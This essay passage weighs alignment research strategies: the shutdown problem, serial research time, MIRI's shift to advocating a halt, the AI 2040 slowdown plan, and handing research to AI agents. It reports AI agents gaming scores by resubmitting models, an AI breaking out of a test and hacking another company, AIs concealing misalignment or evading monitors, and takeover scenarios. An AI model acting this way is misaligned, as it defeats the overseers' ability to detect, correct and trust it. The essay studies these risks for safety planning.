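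Soares and colleagues thought they might be able to repair the coin flaw by making the agent reason about what its actions would cause. They were less hopeful about giving it a reason to protect the button, because the method works by compensating the agent for shutdown. They also didn't know how much effort it should put into protecting the button. An agent that put this above everything else might waste enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Even defining shutdown was difficult, since an agent that instantly stopped controlling all its machines halfway through a construction project could endanger people nearby.

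They think penalising the agent for deception or for blocking the button wouldn't work either, because the agent would look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

Later work has made progress on parts of the problem. Researchers have proved that indifference methods can remove an agent's incentive to control the shutdown instruction, although the agent may still fail to preserve equipment that it uses only during shutdown. Others have given safety goals priority over performance and shown that people can check an agent's safety over a limited number of steps, but not in general. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) take nearly the opposite approach by making shutdown the AI's goal. They argue that this approach can overcome the worry that such an AI would manipulate people into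 switching it off.

These results are some way from anything a developer could use to train a safe model. Nobody writes *N* or *S* into a neural network, and Soares and colleagues expected the right framework to look nothing like theirs. Developers can learn from *Corrigibility* not to assume that an AI that doesn't mind being off will keep its off-switch working. The ten employees in Shlegeris's scenario could apply this lesson to their company's AI agents at almost no cost, but it is much less than a method for building an AI that accepts correction.

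### Serial and parallel research time

Soares argues in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) that a developer whose few researchers had made limited progress would be too late if it waited until the danger was obvious to hire many more. Many people can work at once on parallel research, which includes most observation of how today's models behave. Other research needs serial time because each step depends on the one before. Soares puts most theoretical work on minds in this group. He thinks technical fields often build on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation knows them well enough to replace them.

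In his illustration, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. If powerful AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if doing so somehow completes all 900 person-years of parallel work.

A shorter invented timetable shows what happens when a theoretical programme gets ten times as many staff:

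| Step | 10 researchers | 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Find a workable definition of the problem | 4 years | 3 years |
| Prove what follows from it | 3 years | 2 years |
| Work out what this means for a trained network | 3 years | 2 years |
| Test the result on 200 networks | 2 years | 0.2 years |
| Total | 12 years | 7.2 years |

The larger team does the tests ten times as fast, because each new person can take a few of the networks. It finishes the whole programme only about 1.7 times as fast, because the ninety extra people can't prove theorems about a definition until someone finds it. If powerful AI arrives in eight years, the larger team finishes just in time, but starting a year late would make it miss that date, and more money couldn't make up the delay.

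Extra researchers can also help by trying several definitions at once. This improves the chance that one of them works, but each attempt still takes its minimum time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a more general limit. The effort a project can use depends on whichever is scarcer, its researchers or its means of dividing their work and combining the results. Better tools can raise this limit, and some planners hope that AI systems will shorten the steps that must be done in sequence.

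Soares argues against people who advance AI capabilities and say their work advances alignment even more. He thinks they use up serial time, which is scarce, to get parallel work done a little sooner. The same complaint applies to a low-budget safety technique if it makes AI products more useful and so speeds up the development of more capable systems.

A commenter on the note doubted that the overall arrival date mattered so much, and cared more about the period between people understanding roughly how to build AGI and strong superintelligence arriving. The commenter guessed that each doubling of this period might be worth 0.5–1% of the future. Soares expects it to last a handful of years at most. If he is right, theorists have to do most of their work before it begins.

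If theory is necessary, dropping it now is a mistake, because more money later can't make up for the lost serial time. But if the work needs at least seven years and powerful AI arrives in three, Hobbhahn is right not to bet on it. Starting it would then make sense only if AI might take longer than expected, perhaps because someone delays it, or if an unfinished theory would still be useful.

### Weak feedback and a thin record

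Theorists can also be wrong for years, or forever, about something as basic as what a goal is without noticing, whereas an engineer whose monitor crashes finds out the same day. Soares and colleagues did get a kind of feedback on the shutdown problem without building an agent. They listed what they wanted, proposed a formula and proved that it failed. But they could not prove whether real AI systems would resemble the agent in their model.

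Wentworth looks for feedback in the many familiar physical systems where he can check his mathematics without waiting for a dangerous AI. He studies natural abstractions, which are summaries that fit the world so well that very different minds should arrive at them. His standard example is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies uncertainty about their speeds, so after a short time even a superintelligence could predict the gas's motion only from its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. A human or an alien would have to use the same three quantities.

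He hopes to understand agents and abstractions well enough to make interpretability reliable. Researchers could then search an AI's internal concepts for a good goal and redirect the AI's problem-solving towards it. He isn't committed to these exact steps. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he says he looks for obstacles that many plans would have to overcome.

Wentworth and a collaborator spent most of 2023 and 2024 on natural latents, a mathematical description of information that many parts of a system share and that explains how those parts are related. In 2025 they mainly looked for the next step, a search he described as wide open. They still don't know the general form of high-level laws, such as those of circuits or gases. They know even less about how a neural network represents the structure of the world it has learned from.

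One reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* doubted that concepts such as love and humour would come naturally to an AI, since they may depend on how human minds work. The same reader thought Wentworth was generalising from too few examples and progressing slowly by his own earlier estimates. Another suggested that technical diagrams look simple because people can't keep track of many interactions at once. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, for example, because it would need too many arrows. The doubt about human concepts is the most serious, since the plan depends on finding a good goal among the AI's own concepts, and studying gases can't settle whether such a goal exists there.

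Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of alignment research, estimates that only one to ten people work full-time on the topic, and most of the work it lists is theory. A field this small might be expected to produce little, but a funder can't tell from that whether a larger one would produce more.

Defenders of the older work on agents tend to point to its influence. In a discussion of MIRI's fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), an employee gave the personal opinion that the organisation's agent foundations team had been "a slam dunk at the time", because many of the team's ideas had become foundational to how people in AI discuss agency. A sceptic could accept this and still ask whether any developer has used those ideas to make a model safer.

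### Why MIRI left technical research

Critics of conceptual research often begin with MIRI's own change of direction. In an appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) described technical research as its main focus from 2000 to about 2022, but its 2024 strategy update gives a more complicated history. MIRI's founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, and turned to alignment about three years later. From about 2006 to 2012, the organisation mostly built communities of people interested in reducing the risks from such AI. It made agent foundations its focus in 2013, then moved to much more engineering-heavy research in 2017. In December 2020, Soares wrote that this engineering-heavy push had "largely failed". Agent foundations had been the main priority for only about four years, and a small team continued working on it afterwards.

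MIRI began to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned towards public awareness and governance in 2023, according to its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024). Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected, and in a poll in autumn 2023 the median MIRI researcher predicted AGI within nine years. Politicians and the public had also responded better to warnings about extinction than MIRI had expected. MIRI now works mainly towards an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI.

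Low-budget planners can cite this as evidence that theory probably won't be ready. But MIRI's leaders believe that most of the field avoids the central difficulties of alignment, so their views don't support the cheaper techniques.

MIRI's leaders also judged agent foundations unpromising, which is worse news for its supporters than a shortage of time. Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the organisation had eliminated the team. In the discussion under *MIRI updates*, someone from MIRI explained that its leaders, taken together, didn't have enough hope in the work to keep supporting it. This person still thought the work did more good than harm, and added that MIRI continued to sponsor some other alignment research.

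The decision surprised one reader, who reasoned that a halt is beneficial because researchers can use the extra time, so an organisation that wants a halt should want them to have something to build on. Another reader at first thought the decision was a very bad move, but after talking to the team concluded that its members would be better off in their own institution than in one that had little hope for their work.

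MIRI's staff disagreed as well. One of them, Lisa Thiergart, thought research was what MIRI could do best in the medium to long term, and wanted more of it to be empirical and useful to regulators. A commenter on the strategy update went further, thinking researchers might solve alignment within ten years. By this commenter's count, only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach, and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century also shared an assumption, that a substance called the ether carried light, and they spent decades looking for it until Einstein developed a theory that didn't need it. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the same ideas as Einstein but couldn't give up the old notions of space and time.

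The comparison with physics is a reason not to treat slow progress as proof that a problem is hopeless. But it is poor evidence that a breakthrough is likely, because people mostly remember the fields that had one. If shared assumptions have held alignment theory back, funders should look for theorists who start from different ideas before they enlarge any existing team.

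## The case for delaying more capable systems

A ten-year research programme is too slow only if powerful AI arrives in less than ten years. Low-budget planners take the arrival date as given, but others think it would be better to postpone it.

Two groups have worked out in some detail what a delay would involve. MIRI proposes a halt until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its detailed scenarios, wants the United States and China to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives around 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. Neither group thinks governments are willing to impose such a delay yet.

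### MIRI's halt

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "off switch", the laws, institutions and technical tools needed to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. Most governments don't want a halt, so Barnett and Scher mainly ask them to keep the option open. If governments used the switch, they would first deal with any emergency, such as an AI system that had escaped from its developer. They would then pause development for months or years while they set up a moratorium that could last decades or even centuries.

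The length of a halt depends partly on who joins it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. A halt lasting decades therefore has to cover the whole world.

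Under one draft agreement, a coalition led by two countries would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. Officials would have to approve and monitor any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Governments would also track down existing AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored building.

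The coalition would also ban research that makes AI more capable. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they don't think a limit on chips would last without the ban. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could build it without asking for approval.

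Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the halt once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems and broadly agreed on which methods would work for superintelligence. Governments would also need ways to prevent misuse and a cautious AI project that everyone could monitor. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so they would rather prepare for a long halt and let world leaders shorten it.

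Barnett and Scher think the field doesn't even have a theoretical roadmap for solving the known problems, so a moratorium of months would be far too short. They say little about the order in which researchers should tackle these problems, and think people can mostly decide this during the moratorium, when more of them will be working on it. Possibilities include a slow international project to develop advanced AI, similar to CERN, the physics laboratory that European countries run together; the human enhancement that Yudkowsky and Soares favour; and a search for kinds of AI that are easier to make safe. Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt.

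Leaving these decisions until later is reasonable if the halt lasts for decades, but riskier if it might collapse after five years, because some research has to be done in sequence, as Soares described. A government that began a halt without knowing which slow research to start could lose much of the time it had gained.

### A slowdown until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments hadn't acted. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the proposal as basically an arms control deal, which lets both countries take the time they need without worrying that the other will race ahead. The proposal resembles the best case in Greenblatt's 2025 list of plans.

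Each country would regulate its own companies. The companies would publish how they train their models and what they do in their research data centres, so that rivals could check for cheating and safety researchers could learn from everyone's work. Countries would also build new data centres so that rivals could destroy them if the deal broke down. Otherwise, everyone would come out of the delay with ten or a hundred times as much computing power, and a new race would be even faster than the one they had stopped.

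Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, explained the timing in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The two countries stop AI development for about six months in 2029 while they set up the inspections. They then let it continue cautiously for several years, and stop it again when AI systems are about as good as the top human experts. Kokotajlo puts this second stop in the mid-2030s at one point in the interview and in the late 2030s at another. Companies can still make more copies of the AI they have, so the economy grows extremely fast throughout.

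Researchers would start with control, which means getting useful work out of AI systems without having to trust them. AIs from different companies would watch one another. Other teams would train AIs to get past these monitors, and improve the monitors whenever an AI succeeded. At this point, Kokotajlo expects researchers to find that their AIs are misaligned, perhaps because they are sometimes dishonest.

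The researchers would then change how they train the AIs and see what difference it made. They could remove training tasks that an AI can pass only by cheating, a job that companies in a race don't have time to do properly. They could use interpretability to learn what the AIs were thinking, and redesign the AIs to be easier to understand. Kokotajlo hopes that after a couple of years and a huge investment, they would have expert-level AIs that honestly tried to do what people asked. Nobody could prove that these AIs would stay honest in a new situation.

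Researchers would wait until then to take on the hardest problems, and vast numbers of these AIs would do most of the work. They might invent systems that people could understand from the start, or prove that a system would always behave as intended. Such a system might not be a neural network. If they failed, the countries could keep extending the pause.

This order puts interpretability in the middle and formal guarantees at the end, and it leaves much of the conceptual research to AI. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would work, because the first AIs capable of such research might not solve the problems quickly and might not be aligned. Kokotajlo reports that people at MIRI expect the plan to fail even earlier, when officials approve an AI that only seems to be aligned. He agrees that the plan is most likely to fail this way, especially in its first few years.

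### Why a few months won't do

Kokotajlo's main reason, which Wentworth also mentions, is that a misaligned AI may conceal the problem, so developers see nothing to fix until it is too late. Smaller delays also add up. Between today's models and superintelligence, developers may change their methods several times and train many models with each. To use invented numbers, if they have to stop four times and need five months each time to find the cause and retrain the model, they lose 20 months, which is much longer than the lead most companies are likely to have. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* describes an AI takeover as arguably the most likely outcome even for a responsible company that makes good use of a lead of 1–12 months.

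Time can also help developers accept the alignment tax, the extra resources that safer methods require. Kokotajlo worries that a model that reasons entirely in its own internal numbers, rather than in readable words, might be five times as efficient, which a company in a race would find hard to resist. Companies that had agreed to slow down could keep using models that reason in words. He thinks they could even use a method that needs ten times as much computing power, because they would have ten times as much within a year or two. This only works if they keep building data centres during the delay, as the AI Futures Project proposes.

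Kokotajlo isn't sure that ten years would be enough, and he thinks it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. But he thinks a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might solve the remaining problems in a few years. The choice of 2040 therefore depends heavily on how much research AI can do.

### Why not wait longer

The authors don't expect their plan to happen. Kokotajlo recalls that they gave it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance. Even if it did happen, he puts the chance of a total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He says these numbers are guesses. The 15% is also hard to compare with the 7% that Greenblatt gave for an AI takeover under his most cautious plan, because a catastrophe could take forms other than an AI takeover.

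In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the material, gives his own account of the reasons not to wait until the chance of catastrophe is below 15%, even though waiting might seem better. In his account, the biggest danger of going too slowly is that the treaty falls apart. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades before they lapsed in 2026, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

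A country might also cheat. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing AI chips. If a country secretly used the other 1.5% to build the most dangerous AI it could, it would need somewhat more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, by the group's calculation. Training also gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. Eventually, a university laboratory might have enough computing power to train a dangerous AI, and inspectors couldn't watch every laboratory. Alexander adds that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers remain during a delay.

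Readers who wanted a longer delay challenged these reasons in the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement. One proposed destroying many of the chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. Rebuilding them would take 10–20 years, so a broken treaty wouldn't immediately restart the race. One of the scenario's authors thought this might be at least as good as their own plan. But a secret project with 100,000 chips would be a much greater threat in a world where nobody else had any.

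The same reader doubted that regulators could slow the development of algorithms by more than half. In an imagined example, an Indian company publishes a vague description of a new technique, and other companies copy it before American officials understand it. When tests later suggest that the technique encourages scheming, the president is busy with a war and an environmental conference. Chips and factories are easier to control because inspectors can see them.

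Another reader wanted to use the extra decades to enhance human intelligence. An author replied that raising the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations (about 45 IQ points) would take at least 40 years, and that smarter people might race to build superintelligence too. So people who expect humans to do the research have a reason to want several decades, while those who expect AI to do it can manage with one decade if the AI is trustworthy.

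### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have accepted only much shorter delays. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused parts of their training for weeks in 2026, mainly to strengthen their safeguards. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "an extra year or two".

A pause of a few weeks can be enough to fix a problem that people have already noticed. In July, OpenAI's AI broke out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. An 80,000 Hours interviewer asked Kokotajlo why developers couldn't keep fixing such problems as they went along. His answer about hidden failures also applies to short pauses. In a few weeks, developers can close the gap an AI escaped through, but they still won't know whether a well-behaved AI is waiting for a better opportunity.

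These pauses show that a company will sometimes stop work that makes money. They are weak evidence that it would stop for years, since it may be able to pause for a few weeks without losing its lead. Amodei's year or two is closer to the time that slow research takes. Kokotajlo estimates that this might be enough time to improve control and make a good start on training honest AIs, though he also assumes a huge investment. Researchers would still have to do the work he leaves until last.

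### Matching the work to the delay

How much a delay helps depends on the kind of research. The table gives rough judgements about what people could do with each length of delay.

| Work | Weeks | A year or two | A decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual research | Check an existing argument | Finish one step of a programme | Finish several steps that depend on one another |
| Ambitious interpretability | Investigate one suspicious behaviour | Explain parts of a model and make its reasoning easier to read | Study the same kind of model in depth, or design one that people can understand |
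| Formal guarantees | Review an existing proof | Specify one component and prove something about it | Develop new systems that allow stronger proofs |
| Further delay | Switch off data centres and inspect them | Build monitoring equipment and negotiate a treaty | Keep the treaty working and revise it |

A delay of weeks is mostly useful for the techniques that low-budget planners already favour, but a government can also use a short pause to arrange a longer one. Kokotajlo thinks inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres to check that the chips were off. A crash programme to build data centres that both countries could monitor would take 6–18 months.

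Whether a delay lasts two years or ten could determine whether conceptual research finishes in time. In the invented timetable for a theoretical programme, ten researchers needed 12 years and a hundred needed 7.2. If powerful AI would otherwise arrive in three years, a two-year delay would give them five years, too few for either team, while a ten-year delay would give them 13, enough for both. But Soares's illustration included pieces of research that take 25 years each. If alignment requires work like that and AI can't speed it up, even a delay until 2040 would be too short, and only a halt as long as MIRI's would be enough.

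A long pause would also help interpretability research. Researchers now risk spending years on one model while companies move on to a different design. If capabilities stayed at the same level for several years, researchers could finish explaining a model before it was out of date. They might also persuade developers to choose designs that are easier to explain, because no developer would fall behind its competitors by doing so.

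A long delay can be wasted. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have run about ten exercises in which people play governments and companies that have already agreed in principle to something like their plan. In roughly two of them, the players drastically cut the computing power for AI development but didn't find out how companies used what remained. Few people could work with the AIs, and the AIs couldn't help with alignment research. After several years the players had made little progress. A new American government then removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over.

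Planning exercises mostly reveal what the players and organisers already believe. Someone who thinks alignment needs theory could object that the players wasted the extra time by relying on experiments. One LessWrong commenter made a similar point about MIRI, Wentworth and Byrnes, whose kind of research will need hardly any computing power for decades. A government could therefore limit chips severely without holding these theorists back, but the limits would make large interpretability experiments much harder. Before choosing how to slow AI down, the government would need some idea of which research it was trying to help.

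### Preparing for a delay that may never come

Low-budget planners can object that this preparation will be useless if governments never agree to a delay. Suppose a research plan helps only if something like the 2040 proposal happens, in which case it would lower the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 10%. If the proposal has a 5–20% chance of happening, the plan lowers the overall risk by 0.25 to 1 percentage point. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, the simple monitor added 2.4 points to the chance of success. On these figures, a planner who can afford only one should choose the monitor.

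Preparing for a delay is worth more if it also makes the delay more likely. Suppose having the research plan ready raises the chance of a deal by 2 percentage points, and the deal lowers the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 15%. That reduces the overall risk by another 0.7 points. The research plan and the monitor then look much closer in value, especially if companies might refuse to use the monitor.

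Advocates of delay have some reason to expect that having a research plan ready would help their case. Astral Codex Ten reports Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready. Scher and colleagues want measures that governments can adopt quickly once leaders become alarmed. In Kokotajlo's exercises, presidents often let AI development get out of hand and then suddenly tried to shut everything down after an incident, usually too late. A president in that position would find it easier to justify a long pause if researchers could explain what they needed the time for. With a plan ready, researchers could also start work immediately.

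Nobody has shown that a research plan would persuade a government to delay more capable systems. Kokotajlo says that even people in Washington can't predict what will be politically possible in a few years. One reader in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that much of the scenario was too strange to persuade policymakers. A president might also agree to a pause because voters were frightened, without caring how researchers used it.

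Some preparation would be useful even without a lasting deal. Kokotajlo points out that if a treaty collapsed after a few years, people would keep whatever they had learned about AI. Companies could build monitoring equipment into new data centres for perhaps 0.1–1% of the centres' cost, and governments could use it to enforce much weaker rules. Conceptual research is also a fairly inexpensive bet, and waiting for a treaty would set it back the most, because so much of the work has to be done in sequence.

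## The case for leaving slow research to AI systems

A late start on slow research matters much less if AI systems can do the research quickly. Many low-budget planners hope for this. They think people only need to reach the point where AIs can do alignment research as well as the best human experts. The AIs would then work out the theory, explain how the networks work and prove whatever is provable.

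AI systems might do slow research very quickly. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of AIs, each working perhaps fifty times as fast as a person. Each could do a decade or two of thinking within months. At that speed, theoretical work that takes a person 25 years would take six months, though an experiment that runs for a month would still take a month.

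Greenblatt would much prefer to have more time. But if a company is in a great hurry and can't get more, he thinks its best option is probably a handoff to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires.

### What a handoff requires

A handoff can go well only if the AIs that take over are not scheming and do good work even on vague questions where nobody can check the answer. Greenblatt's essay mostly assumes that someone has dealt with scheming separately, and focuses on the quality of the work.

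If the first AIs are good enough to notice their own faults and build successors with fewer of them, each generation should be more trustworthy than the last, so the first ones don't have to be perfect. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this can happen, but less sure how good the first AIs have to be. He suggests aiming for judgement as good as that of top human experts.

Greenblatt thinks expert disagreement about alignment is a weaker objection than it seems, even if it means nobody knows whose judgement to copy. Rohin Shah, Kokotajlo and Soares disagree about a great deal, but he thinks AIs with judgement comparable to any of theirs would probably be good enough. Poor judgement within that range might make the work five times slower without ruining it.

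He guesses that if the first AIs are good enough, they have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with only about a month of lead time. Most of the danger is therefore in getting to AIs that good.

### The AI 2040 roadmap

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen describe how a company might get there in the alignment roadmap published with *AI 2040*. They wrote it for the careful company of Plan C, with a lead of 1 to 12 months and leaders who accept some delay but lean towards going ahead. The roadmap is a very rough draft, and it has four phases:

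| Phase | When it starts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | It has already started | People do most of the safety research, on AIs too weak to be a major danger |
| Mitigation and elicitation | AIs make the labour in AI research about three times as productive | The company guards against scheming and gets as much safety research as it can from its AIs |
| Pause | AIs have just enough general ability for a handoff | The company stops making AIs more capable and uses most of its lead to make these ones trustworthy |
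| After the handoff | The company decides that its AIs will manage the situation better than people would | AIs do the research, build their successors and deal with the risk from rivals |

A late pause is more productive than an early one because more capable AIs can do more of the safety research. But if a company waits too long, its AIs become harder to oversee and more likely to scheme without anyone noticing. The roadmap therefore puts the pause, and then the handoff, at about the lowest level of ability that would work. But Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to keep making AIs more capable while putting off a deliberate handoff, until people are too slow to follow what the AIs are doing.

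Greenblatt and Larsen think an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of their own plan, because the company has so little time that it would sometimes have to go ahead with the handoff despite substantial risk. If a handoff looked too dangerous, the company could try something else, such as running human minds on computers, but that would be very hard with a short lead. A planner who leaves theory to AIs because of this roadmap is relying on a plan that Greenblatt and Larsen think may well fail.

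The roadmap also predicts that AIs will speed up safety research much less before the handoff than after it. While their multiplier on AI research labour rises from 3 to 15, they would make safety research only about three times as fast on average. In one estimate, the speed-up for safety research is the labour multiplier raised to the power of 0.6, which gives 1.9 at the start of this period and 5.1 at the end.

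At three times the normal speed, a company with a full year's lead would get three years of safety research. AIs would be more useful during the pause, when Larsen's very uncertain estimate is that they would speed up AI research 5 to 100 times. By the same rule, safety research would speed up roughly 2.6 to 16 times, so a six-month pause would yield between one and eight years of research. A ten-year programme wouldn't finish during the pause. Leaving the slowest work to AIs therefore means leaving it until after the handoff, when people can no longer check most of it.

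### What automated researchers have done so far

AIs can already make progress on alignment problems that somebody knows how to score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known failures to fix, including deception, obeying jailbreaks and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on one chip, and the agents could work for up to 48 hours.

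The agents tried to improve three to five test scores at once. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed. A model that rose from 60% to 70%, for example, closed a quarter of the gap. The researchers gave a method zero overall if even one score did not improve, and they disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

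For each of the ten failures, the agents' best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further trials kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because their result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, while the people couldn't test or revise their ideas. But when Chen and colleagues started new agents from the human ideas, those agents did no better than agents that chose their own direction. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a luckier score.

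This is very good news for low-budget planners who want quick fixes to known failures, but it is weak evidence about conceptual research, which has no score to improve. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Their agents also relied on published methods. In 98% of attempts to fix the failure of agreeing with users, they used versions of one approach. When the agents had to work without a literature review, the share of the gap they closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this was a single trial. Conceptual research, such as defining what a goal is, offers far fewer successful methods to copy.

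Open-ended research has gone much worse. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

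The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents came up with ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither spent half of its $3,000. A second attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

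Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had done the work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which could do better. Both questions came from machine learning rather than alignment theory, so the results are only indirect evidence about conceptual work. But a theorist also needs the skills these agents lacked, such as recognising that an approach has failed and starting again. These skills matter even more in theoretical work, because no experiment will make the failure obvious.

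The agents got useful criticism from other AIs. Over dozens of drafts, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the faults that the human graders later noticed. The agents usually responded by adding caveats. If AIs learn to recognise bad research before they can do good research, a company could use them to filter out much of the bad work. But these reviewers applied the familiar standards of machine-learning papers, and researchers haven't agreed on comparable standards for judging a new theory of goals.

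### Research that is hard to check

Developers train AIs by rewarding good results, so AIs tend to improve fastest at work that somebody can grade. Developers can check a program by running tests, but they get much poorer feedback on a philosophical argument. The AI 2040 roadmap warns that AIs are already quite good at producing arguments that look like valid philosophy but aren't.

The shutdown problem shows how such a mistake could get through. An AI could have proposed the flawed formula that Soares and colleagues studied and supplied a correct proof with it. Soares and colleagues found the flaw because they had thought hard about what a solution needed to do, but a reviewer with a hundred other proposals to read might miss it.

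Even if no AI schemes, fairly careful reviewers could accept mostly wrong answers. Suppose AIs produce 100 theoretical proposals, 10 of which are right, and reviewers accept 9 of those 10. If the reviewers also accept 2% of the wrong ones, about five-sixths of the accepted proposals are right. If they accept 30% of the wrong ones because the mistakes are plausible, they accept 9 right proposals and 27 wrong ones. Producing more proposals wouldn't improve that ratio, and training the AIs on the reviewers' opinions could make it worse, because the AIs would learn which mistakes the reviewers miss.

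Greenblatt thinks that checking several years' worth of conceptual research can take people many months or even years, because they have to absorb most of the same background as whoever did the work. One reader put rough numbers on his argument. If a company has three months to make 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress, its research has to go 100 to 500 times as fast as it does now. Better methods of supervision might let people check ten times as much, but probably not a hundred times as much. A company that insisted on checking everything would lose most of the speed that made AI research attractive.

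AIs might learn to do conceptual work from imperfect feedback, since people do, and groups of people seem able to improve at it. Companies also want AIs that do well on moderately hard-to-check tasks, because customers will pay for them. But a company can make a lot of money from tasks that are easy to grade and hope the skills carry over. Greenblatt expects commercial pressure to solve a reasonable fraction of the problem but not enough of it.

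Wei Dai, who has written about philosophy and AI for many years, worries that philosophical progress may lag behind other kinds of progress. *AI 2040* depends on philosophy keeping up. For example, its scenario bans slavery and torture as people settle space, and leaves superintelligent AIs to work out exactly what those words cover. A co-author replied that the AIs might be competent enough at philosophy to solve nearly all such problems. But he agreed that making them that competent could be very difficult and wouldn't necessarily happen by default, and he wished the team had thought about it more carefully. He hoped that people would make progress during the many years they spend with roughly human-level AIs in the scenario, though a company with a lead of a few months wouldn't have that time.

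### What people would have to do first

Before a company relies on AIs for conceptual research, it needs a way to test whether they do it well. Greenblatt suggests removing a field's later discoveries from an AI's training data and seeing whether it can rediscover them. This could work in a field like string theory, where people already know enough to judge the answers. He also suggests asking AIs to reproduce or improve on unpublished research from MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how AI could cause extreme suffering. That research may be close to the hardest work the AIs would have to do, and they can't have read it.

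Developers could also deliberately supervise an AI badly and then have better supervisors grade its work. If the work was much worse than the first supervisors thought, the developers could expect a similar gap on research that even their best people couldn't follow.

A realistic test would have to be long. If AIs were going to work alone for five months after a handoff, the company could first give them a one-month trial. At fifty times human speed, they would do about four years' worth of work in that month. The company could spare a month for the trial, but it might then need years to check the results.

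Greenblatt expects this testing to be "a huge mess" if a company has to do it in a few months, but much easier with a few years to spare. It needs a lot of human labour and judgement, which AIs can't easily replace until they are nearly ready for a handoff. So even a plan to leave slow research to AIs requires people to do some of it themselves.

People would also have to state the problems precisely. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, AIs find promising methods, and people refine them. They point out that their agents have nothing to aim for when a failure has no test. In theoretical work, the closest thing to a test is an exact list of what a solution must do. Soares and colleagues wrote such a list for the shutdown problem, and anyone can use it to reject a formula that breaks one of its conditions. Once someone writes down an exact conjecture, AI theorem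 provers might settle it quickly. But they can't determine whether it was the right conjecture, and thousands of fast AIs could do an enormous amount of work on the wrong one.

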